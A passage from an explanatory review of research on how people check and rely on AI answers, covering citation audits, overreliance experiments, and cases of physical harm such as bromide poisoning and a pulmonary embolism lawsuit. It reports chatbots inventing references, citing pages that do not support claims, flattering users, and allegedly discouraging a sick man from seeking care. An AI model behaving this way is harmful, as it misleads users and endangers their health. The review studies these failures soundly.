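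The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as the location of the study. On longer answers, which were lists or summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with an AI explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. People accepted long answers much more often with AI explanations than with passages or the full article.

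This part of the analysis was exploratory, but long answers are most like a typical chatbot answer. Some of the false long answers were partly true. One list of recommended actions correctly included feeding on estates in the Cairngorms, a Scottish mountain range. It also included hunting restrictions and a public education campaign, which the article had not recommended. Three paragraphs from the article may confirm the first item but not mention the other two, so the reader can't tell whether they appear elsewhere in the article.

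### How a citation can fail

A citation can name a source that does not exist. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, a study of academic researchers at work, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched a participant ask a chatbot for sources three times and receive invented references in correct academic format. Users can catch this by searching for the title, but lawyers have cited invented cases in court without doing so.

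An AI answer may cite a real source that doesn't support its claim, or even contradicts it. A test of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, included a parent's question about whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. Another overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the pages it cited, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

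Readers have a harder time noticing when citations support only part of an answer. An AI overview gave the date of the 2026 Oscars and said they would end around 10:30 p.m. The cited pages confirmed the date, but their only mention of a 10:30 finish was about the 2025 ceremony. A reader who opened a page and found the date might well assume the time was there too.

A source may also support the claim but be wrong itself, and opening it then makes the reader more confident in an error. According to the survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), Vykopal and colleagues judged 71% to 86% of the sources cited by AI assistants to be credible, depending on the assistant and topic. The survey also gives the main result of *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), which audited four AI search engines using 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the cited pages that a detector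 could classify, it labelled about 16% as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page may be accurate, but such a page is weak confirmation of a chatbot's claim if another model made the same error.

Two audits disagree about whether AI Overviews cite better or worse sources than ordinary Google results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) scored the credibility of whole websites for trending searches of all kinds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the websites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the entire first page of results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) scored individual pages for health questions. The pages cited in AI Overviews did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six measures, such as whether the author or publisher had recognised expertise. Google's ranking favours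 hospitals and government agencies for these questions.

### How often cited sources support the answer

Audits of AI search began with *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues had people check the citations of four services. They measured *citation precision*, the share of citations that support their accompanying statement, and *citation recall*, the share of statements fully supported by their citations. A service that cites accurately but rarely can have high precision and low recall. Precision averaged 74.5% and ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% across the services. Recall was lower, at 58.7% for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 67.6% for NeevaAI.

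| Audit | Systems | What the auditors counted | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four AI search engines, 2023 | Citations | 74.5% |
| *DeepTRACE* (2025) | AI search and "deep research" tools | Citations | 40% to 80%, depending on the system |
| Xu and colleagues | Google AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | Claims | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews on health, September 2026 | Statements with citations | 57% |

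*DeepTRACE* tested tools that search the web at length and write a report. These tools could cite sources for most of what they wrote, but the sources they listed did not support large fractions of their statements, so more citations do not necessarily mean better support.

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and split the resulting Google overviews into 98,020 claims, which a language model compared with the cited pages. It classified 7.0% of the claims as unsupported, 2.7% as contradicted and 1.4% as having conflicting sources. Some of the 7.0% may have had support on social media or YouTube, which Google often cites but the researchers left out. But they also counted claims with only loose support, such as the finishing time of the Oscars, as supported.

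The typical overview contained about 13 claims and cited eight pages. At an error rate of 11%, that is between one and two unsupported claims per overview, and a reader might have to search all eight pages to find them.

Agnoli and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions and used a different model to compare the statements in the answers with their cited sources. That model classed 47% of the cited statements as supported. Because it was stricter than human checkers, the researchers corrected the figure to 57%, plus or minus about 12 points. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

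Several differences could explain why this result is so much worse than that of Xu and colleagues. The health questions were longer and harder than trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues also compared each statement with the pages cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited. If one cited page supports a claim but the overview links the claim to a different page, the claim fails the stricter test and passes the looser one. The stricter test is closer to what a reader finds when clicking a link.

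AI answers can also become harder to check against their linked pages even as they become more accurate. The start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, examined 4,326 Google searches. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of overviews were correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that readers could not confirm from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes". If the figures are right, users of the newer model would see fewer errors but have more trouble confirming correct answers.

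Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between well-supported citations and accuracy. They scored the overviews against lists that doctors had written of what a good answer should include and avoid. Overviews with no citations did as well as those with them, at about 40% of the available points. The researchers suggest that the model may draw mainly on what it learned in training, or write an answer first and look for matching sources afterwards.

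However, the scores are a weak test of whether individual claims are true, because most of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content. Readers can't tell from a citation what an answer has left out. The finding still means that patients can't use the presence of links to judge whether an overview covers what a doctor would want it to.

### How often people open the sources

In ordinary searches, people almost never open the sources of an AI summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a search page had an AI summary, they clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16%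 of visits to pages without one.

Pew Research Center had to reconstruct the summaries by repeating the searches in April, and it recorded at most three sources for each, so it will have missed some clicks. Many searches need no checking, and people could have checked a summary through an ordinary result. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so the lower rate of such clicks may not be due only to the kinds of question that produce summaries.

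People check citations more often when a study gives them a reason to. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants checked the citations in a chatbot's answers. Participants did so in about 10% of cases, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least one. Some of the citations were random, and after checking these, people trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

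Participants in the experiment with Theta opened a source in 26% of cases when they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, in which 16 people described their thinking aloud to a researcher, the figure was 64%. People probably check less often at home than in experiments where they know someone will judge their answers.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people were more likely to do so. All the sources were real and most were accurate, yet people who opened one still usually got the question wrong. Readers given a link to a long page still have to find the relevant sentence and recognise that it conflicts with the answer.

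Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academic researchers, who had more practice at checking information than most people. The participants spent half an hour on a task from their own work, using a chatbot of their choice, and did not know that the study was about checking. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. This saves effort on material they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen, and that a researcher may already have built other ideas on the claim by the time it does.

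Some participants checked one item and trusted the rest. One had received inaccurate quotations before, so they looked up a quotation in the original paper, found it, and accepted the next two without checking. Others noticed an error but carried on because it didn't affect their task. Participants sometimes checked unfamiliar material less than familiar material, because they often decided to check when an answer conflicted with something they already knew.

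As described above, those who did open sources found that links led to missing or unrelated pages, and that some papers had relevant titles but did not support the claims. One participant said they could not have known this until they "really checked the paper". Searching a paper for the chatbot's wording often failed because the chatbot had rephrased the original, so the researcher could not tell whether the claim was absent or worded differently.

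With only 16 participants, the study cannot show how common any of this is. Thinking aloud also reveals more about when people decide to check a claim than when they decide not to, because they seldom mention claims they accept without thinking about them.

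## How often people follow wrong answers, and how sure they feel

A reader who never opens the sources still has to decide whether to use the answer. To study that decision, researchers give people AI answers, knowing which ones are right, and record what people do with them. The AI in these experiments is usually wrong far more often than a current model would be, because otherwise there would be too few errors to study.

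### Counting right and wrong answers separately

The overall rate at which people accept AI answers can't show whether they rely on the AI sensibly. The table compares three invented users. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions if the AI is right 95% of the time | Good decisions if it is right 50% of the time |
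|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Judges each answer | 90% | 30% | 89% | 80% |
| Distrusts most answers | 40% | 10% | 42.5% | 65% |

Of the three users, the one who accepts every answer makes the most good decisions with the more accurate AI, despite never catching an error, and the fewest with the less accurate AI. Researchers therefore have to report overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and underreliance (rejecting right ones) separately.

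Studies also differ in which questions they count. Some count every question the AI would have answered wrongly, and others count only those on which the person consulted the AI. The second method gives a higher rate of following wrong answers if many people don't consult it.

People can also agree with a wrong AI answer without being influenced by it, because some would have made the same mistake on their own. If 40% of people make a certain mistake without help and 60% make it after the AI does, the AI accounts for 20 of those 60 percentage points. Measuring the AI's influence requires a comparison group without AI, which several of the experiments below lack.

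### An assistant that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person answered seven reasoning questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

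Participants could consult a GPT-4o assistant as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the obvious wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants, a third of whom had no assistant. The others had one and opened it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without an assistant got 45.8% of the questions right. People with one got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was wrong. Both of these figures include questions on which they didn't open it.

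News reports give both 80% and 73% as the share of wrong answers that people accepted. The 80% comes from the first experiment alone, while the 73% pools all the experiments, including a group who followed fewer wrong answers because they had payments and feedback. Both figures count only the questions on which a participant opened the assistant and it was wrong. In the first experiment, people accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of all questions for which one was available.

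Some of the people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake anyway, because the assistant gave the answer that comes to mind first. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is so a better measure of the harm than the 80% rate of following wrong answers. But the 31.5% includes people who never opened the assistant. If they did as well as the group that had no assistant, the people who opened it and got a wrong answer were right only about 19% of the time.

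Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They inferred the lack of scrutiny from the answers people submitted, so a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would count the same as one who copied the answer without thinking.

In one of the other two experiments, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the other, some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right.

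| Experiment | Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No time limit or payment per answer | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third | No payment per answer or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third | Payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people less accurate, but it did not reliably change how well they separated right advice from wrong. Without the assistant, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, people who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3% of questions right when it was accurate and 12.1% when it was wrong. With an accurate assistant, they therefore did better than people who had neither the assistant nor a time limit.

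Payment and feedback had a larger effect. People rejected more than twice as many wrong answers and accepted slightly more right ones, so they hadn't simply become suspicious of the assistant. Because the same group received both, the experiment can't show which one made the difference. Feedback is harder to provide than payment outside a laboratory.

The group with payment and feedback still did much worse when the assistant was wrong. They got 64.2% of questions right without it and 45.5% right when it was wrong, a difference of about 19 points. In the group without payment or feedback, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a difference of about 12 points. Motivated people followed fewer wrong answers, but when they did follow one, it was more likely to replace an answer they would have got right by themselves.

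The assistant also made people more confident. In the first experiment, participants with the assistant rated their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it. Some of this increase was justified, because they were also more accurate, averaging about 51% compared with 46%. But confidence rose by about 12 points and accuracy by about 5, and participants who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

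In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence after every question. Their ratings averaged 82.2 when the assistant was available and 77.5 when it wasn't, and were about the same whether the assistant was right or wrong. Participants were still more often right when they felt more confident, as Steyvers and colleagues also found.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were less likely to follow wrong answers. This relationship did not appear in the second experiment.

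### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Participants in those experiments had no explicit option to decline a question. In the five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), participants could leave an answer blank or say that they didn't know. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*.

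The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI could request its answer to each question. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. Three of the experiments also had groups who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining to answer.

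| Experiment | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Declined without AI, money at stake | Declined with AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with access to AI almost never declined to answer. Among those with no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. With AI, they gave more answers but fewer correct ones, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it.

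Press accounts differ on how much confidence rose, and the paper is also inconsistent. Confidence "nearly doubled" according to the abstract, but was about two and a half times as high according to the discussion. Only Experiment 2 measured it, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it, about two and a half times as high. With money at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5, nearly double.

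Payments made people more careful about the AI. In Experiment 2, people with money at stake requested the AI's answer to fewer of the six questions (4.9 on average, compared with 5.4 without money at stake), and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payments on declining, but they found no evidence of this in any experiment.

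Even so, declining would have saved most participants money. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, people should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. In Experiment 2, people with AI got 17% of questions right and declined 2%, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that when participants declined to answer less often, they can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. The AI was unreliable on these questions, but participants didn't know that the researchers had picked ones the model would get wrong. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films could reasonably expect another right answer. The newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, all failed on the hardest question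 but were often right on the others.

The experiments therefore show that people adopt an available answer instead of admitting they don't know, but they don't show how often this hurts people in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the AI is usually right. It would be surprising if they declined more often then, and they would also have less reason to.

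### When people are free to search

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could use any website or other AI tool, as people can in ordinary life, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Many of the wrong answers were close to the truth. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, based on a 2001 study, but the chatbot sometimes answered Asian elephants. Elephants also passed the test, in a better-known 2006 study, so anyone who looked them up would have found sources confirming that they recognise themselves.

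Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other sources, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to visit ordinary websites. Whether the chatbot's answer was right had no measurable effect on whether participants checked it.

Participants probably checked more than they would at home. They knew that the extension recorded their visits, and each question came with a web search button. Many others abandoned the survey when asked to install the extension. The researchers also excluded people who had agreed with all six answers and finished in under five minutes. Some of these people probably weren't paying attention, but others may have been among those who relied on the chatbot most.

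About half of the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but had the same factual content as the neutral version. Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of participants who saw the neutral version, after the researchers accounted for differences such as trust. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth nudges people towards wrong answers when they are uncertain.

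However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. A simpler reading is that the warm style made people slightly more willing to agree with anything the chatbot told them. The style didn't significantly change their accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. The effect on agreement is also less certain than the researchers' conclusion implies, because it wasn't significant across all answers together. Still, this study is a fairer test of a friendly manner than Takayanagi and colleagues' comparison of financial advisers, because it varied only the style, while the advisers also gave different information.

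Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, while visits to ordinary websites did not predict accuracy. They suggest that checking with another AI could be an alternative to web search. But individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI tools than they usually did, so people who consult other AI tools may simply be better at this kind of question.

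Use of other AI tools predicted accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not significantly when it was wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most. Web search was at a disadvantage because the researchers had taken the wrong options from common misleading search results. The result therefore does not show that web search is useless for catching an ordinary error, such as the wrong date in the ibuprofen answer.

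### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Expertise helps people reject wrong answers to some extent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

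| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When given a wrong suggestion, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to read the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. These figures compare performance after wrong advice with performance after right advice, not with performance without advice, so part of each drop in accuracy may come from losing useful help.

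Language models have a similar effect on diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

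Doctors who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Three of the first group's six recommendations were sound. If that group did as well as the other doctors on those three cases, its scores on the three cases with flawed recommendations must have been about 28 points lower.

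About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not prevent the effect. The trial can't show whether the training reduced it, because every participant was trained. It also had no group without AI.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI recommendations greatly improved their decisions, while wrong ones reduced their accuracy to significantly below the baseline. The review also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check.

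Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI's mistake when they could see evidence of it. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors, each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

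The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the right answer was 0.

| Experiment | AI's label for the patient | Patients treated | Doctors' rating of effectiveness | Correct rating |
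|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | High sensitivity | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Low sensitivity | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | High sensitivity | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug does nothing | Low sensitivity | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors treated patients labeled "high sensitivity" more often and rated the drug about 20 points more effective for them. If the patients and drug had been real, doctors in the first experiment would have withheld a useful treatment from many people because of a wrong label.

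The doctors' decisions made the label harder to disprove. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of them recovered, about 65% compared with 48% of the other patients. If a doctor compared the groups without separating treated from untreated patients, the comparison would have seemed to confirm the AI's label. The doctors also left only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little evidence of what happened without the drug.

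The AI label accounts for only part of the error in the second experiment, the 20-point difference between the groups. Doctors rated a useless drug 47 even for patients labeled "low sensitivity". People often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the researchers chose a high recovery rate because it encourages this mistake. In an earlier study by the same team, anonymous internet users showed a similar pattern with a classification that the researchers did not attribute to AI, so any authoritative label might have this effect.

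Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing about the invented disease and did not know whether anyone had tested the AI, and they are trained to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But these reasons excuse their treatment decisions more easily than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 results.

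### Rejecting right answers

People also lose out when they reject correct answers. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct. This helped them avoid errors, but it also led them to reject correct answers. One participant said that chatbots were "mostly wrong", although half of the answers were right.

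In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report a trial in which fifty doctors worked through up to six cases. Half of the doctors had access to a language model as well as their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with the model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors could have gained a lot from using it but hardly did.

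The doctors may have seen correct suggestions and rejected them, which would be underreliance. They may also have left out details of the case or asked the model too few questions, and so never seen a better answer. The scores alone can't separate these explanations. The 2024 model is also long out of date, and doctors have had more practice with chatbots since.

People can also get more answers wrong by avoiding the AI altogether, although an experiment may not show this. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about a third of the participants used the assistant once or never. With no time limit, they got 51.5% of the questions right. Frequent users got 80.0% right when the assistant was accurate and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. Because the assistant was wrong half the time, people who avoided it did no worse than frequent users. If it had been right 95% of the time and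 people had used it in the same way, the frequent users would have averaged about 77%.

### How far the results apply to better models

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the assistant raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 14 when it was wrong. If people used the assistant in the same way whatever its error rate, it would have to be wrong more than about 64% of the time to lower average accuracy. With an error rate of 5%, it would raise average accuracy by about 23 points.

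Whether an assistant helps or harms overall depends on how well people do without it. In the group with payment and feedback, right answers from the assistant added about 17 points and wrong ones took away about 19, so it would do net harm if it was wrong more than about 47% of the time. This calculation assumes that right and wrong answers matter equally, but one wrong answer about a drug dose can do more harm than many right answers do good.

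The share of wrong answers people accept would probably change with a better model, but these experiments don't show by how much. People who meet fewer errors might accept an even larger share of those that remain. Dratsch and colleagues imitated this by starting with ten correct suggestions, but they had no comparison group that saw early mistakes, so the experiment can't show that the correct start made a difference. Acceptance might also be lower in everyday use, because researchers often choose tricky questions on which people are easy to mislead, and some everyday errors would be more obvious. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with doctors, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, but also put deliberate errors into three of its six recommendations.

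The stakes were low in almost all of these experiments. Participants risked a few cents, and the doctors treated fictional patients. Real consequences would probably make many people more careful, as small payments did in two of the studies. But people at work may also have less time, other tasks to finish and no way to find out whether they were right.

A more basic limitation is that participants usually had to accept or reject one short answer, such as the assistant's price for the ball. Someone reading a partly true answer can reject its conclusion but remember a false detail, or accept the whole answer because most of it is correct. If a student copies all eight claims about ibuprofen into an essay, it makes little sense to count this simply as accepting a right or wrong answer.

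In Nahar and colleagues' study, readers found small fabrications harder to recognise than large ones, so people may accept false claims in partly true answers even more often than they accept wholly wrong answers. Researchers could test this by giving people a long AI answer to use in a task, recording which of its true and false claims they adopt, and comparing them with people who do the task without AI.

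## Physical harm from health and safety advice

In the experiments described so far, people lost a few cents or got a lower score for a wrong answer. Outside the laboratory, people follow chatbot advice about drugs, symptoms and mountain paths, and a mistake can injure them.

### From a false claim to an injury

A chatbot's mistake normally hurts someone only if the user believes the answer and acts on it, and nobody intervenes in time.

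In the earlier example, a chatbot recommends ibuprofen for a sore back to a woman who hasn't mentioned that she is in late pregnancy. It correctly tells her the usual adult dose and that she can buy the drug without a prescription, and she can confirm both on the packet. She has no reason to doubt the answer, so she buys a box in a supermarket, where no doctor or pharmacist asks her any questions. After that, only reading the leaflet in the box might stop her from taking the drug.

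If the chatbot had told her to rub bleach on her back, she would have ignored it. A partly true answer differs from an obviously bad one mainly in that people believe it. They may also be less likely to mention it to a friend or pharmacist who could catch the error, because it doesn't seem strange to them.

The table uses invented numbers to show outcomes for every 1,000 people who receive each kind of dangerous answer. In both rows, half of the people who believe the answer act on it.

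| Kind of answer | Receive it | Believe it | Act on it | Nobody stops them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously bad | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Partly true | 1,000 | 600 | 300 | 240 |

If in both cases other people stopped half of those who acted, the partly true answer would still leave 150 people at risk, 30 times as many as the obviously bad answer. The rest of the gap comes from assuming that others stop only a fifth of the people who act on a partly true answer. Not everyone who follows dangerous advice is harmed, so the last column counts people at risk, not injuries.

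The same steps apply outside medicine. In 2025 the BBC reported on Dana Yao, who used ChatGPT with her husband to plan a sunset hike up Mount Misen in Japan. The mountain, the path and the ropeway down were all real, but ChatGPT said the last ropeway was at 17:30, and the couple found at the top that it had already closed. A wrong closing time is harmless until someone relies on it, and they were relying on it to get down from a summit at dusk. The BBC also described two tourists in Peru who planned to walk alone to a "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A local guide recognised that no such canyon existed, but he had heard about their plans only by chance.

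### The bromide case

In the most closely documented medical case, a 60-year-old man developed bromism (bromide poisoning) after replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His doctors, Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describe the case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised to find only advice on reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to try removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online.

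He later went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. During his first day in hospital he became more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. Doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he left.

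The idea behind the swap was chemically sound. Bromine sits directly below chlorine in the periodic table, so their ions have the same charge and a similar size, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains. Bromide can therefore replace chloride in many chemical processes, including some in the body. This similarity also makes bromide toxic when eaten, because in the brain it passes through the channels that normally carry chloride into and out of nerve cells and disrupts the cells' electrical activity.

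A true statement such as "bromide can replace chloride" could thus become dangerous advice when the man applied it to his diet. If he had looked the statement up, he would have found it confirmed, but he needed to know whether people can safely eat bromide. The swap also made no sense as health advice, because sodium bromide still contains sodium, the part of table salt he had read that he should reduce.

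Even the hospital's equipment mistook one ion for the other. The standard blood test counted bromide as chloride, so a man who had been avoiding chloride appeared to have too much of it. The doctors noticed a problem when they compared the reading with two others:

anion gap = sodium − chloride − bicarbonate = 141 − 126 − 36 = −21

This figure is normally positive, and a strongly negative one suggests a reading is wrong. With help from poison control specialists, the doctors ruled out other explanations and settled on bromide as the cause.

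The doctors had no access to the patient's conversation with ChatGPT and wrote that they would never know its contents with certainty. From the dates, they inferred that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read there that bromide could replace chloride. The doctors thought this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning.

The doctors also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore produce such an answer, but the patient may not have received the same one, because a chatbot's replies depend on the earlier messages in a conversation.

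Some later accounts go further than the evidence supports. Live Science reports that the chatbot suggested the swap, and that the doctors tested it with questions about removing chloride from the diet, although their published question did not mention diet. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, say the man followed advice on reducing his salt intake. If ChatGPT did tell him that the swap was for cleaning products, its answer may have contained no false claim, and the mistake was his. The same answer would have been dangerously wrong if he had explained that he wanted something to eat.

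The doctors' main criticism applies either way. They think a medical expert would have been very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient who wanted to replace table salt, and would have asked why the patient was asking. An OpenAI spokesperson told Live Science in 2025 that the company was working to reduce such risks and to train its products to direct users to professional advice.

### The pulmonary embolism lawsuit

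Two lawsuits from 2026 include much more of the conversations, but the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which parts to quote. No court has tested the allegations.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). A year earlier he had nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. He alleges that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, encouraged him to stay in a recliner for weeks and discouraged him from seeking treatment.

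Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) describes a gradual change in the health advice ChatGPT gave Winters. When he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024, it listed possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. By the following spring it was giving him a dosing schedule for supplements, and its disclaimers had allegedly become rarer as the conversations grew longer. More disclaimers might not have changed much, since Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent link between disclaimers and people's intention to seek a second opinion.

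On 8 June 2025 Winters became so dizzy during a sermon that he had to stop. An emergency crew examined him and told him he appeared stable. He went on leave and spent most of his time in the recliner. ChatGPT allegedly told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure. Two days after the sermon he had to crawl to the bathroom, and he sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor. It told him how to get back to his chair but, according to the complaint, did not tell him to get medical help.

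The table compares some of the alleged statements with the doctors' findings, as the complaint reports them.

| What ChatGPT allegedly told Winters | How it compares |
|---|---|
| Numbness in the thigh has several possible causes, and he should consult a healthcare provider | Sound advice |
| The nervous system may heal more slowly than a patient would like | True in general, but no help in finding out what was wrong |
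| His dizziness came from dysautonomia | One hospital doctor rejected this, and another note called it less likely |
| Resting in the recliner was protecting his future | Doctors concluded that the embolism had developed because he moved too little |
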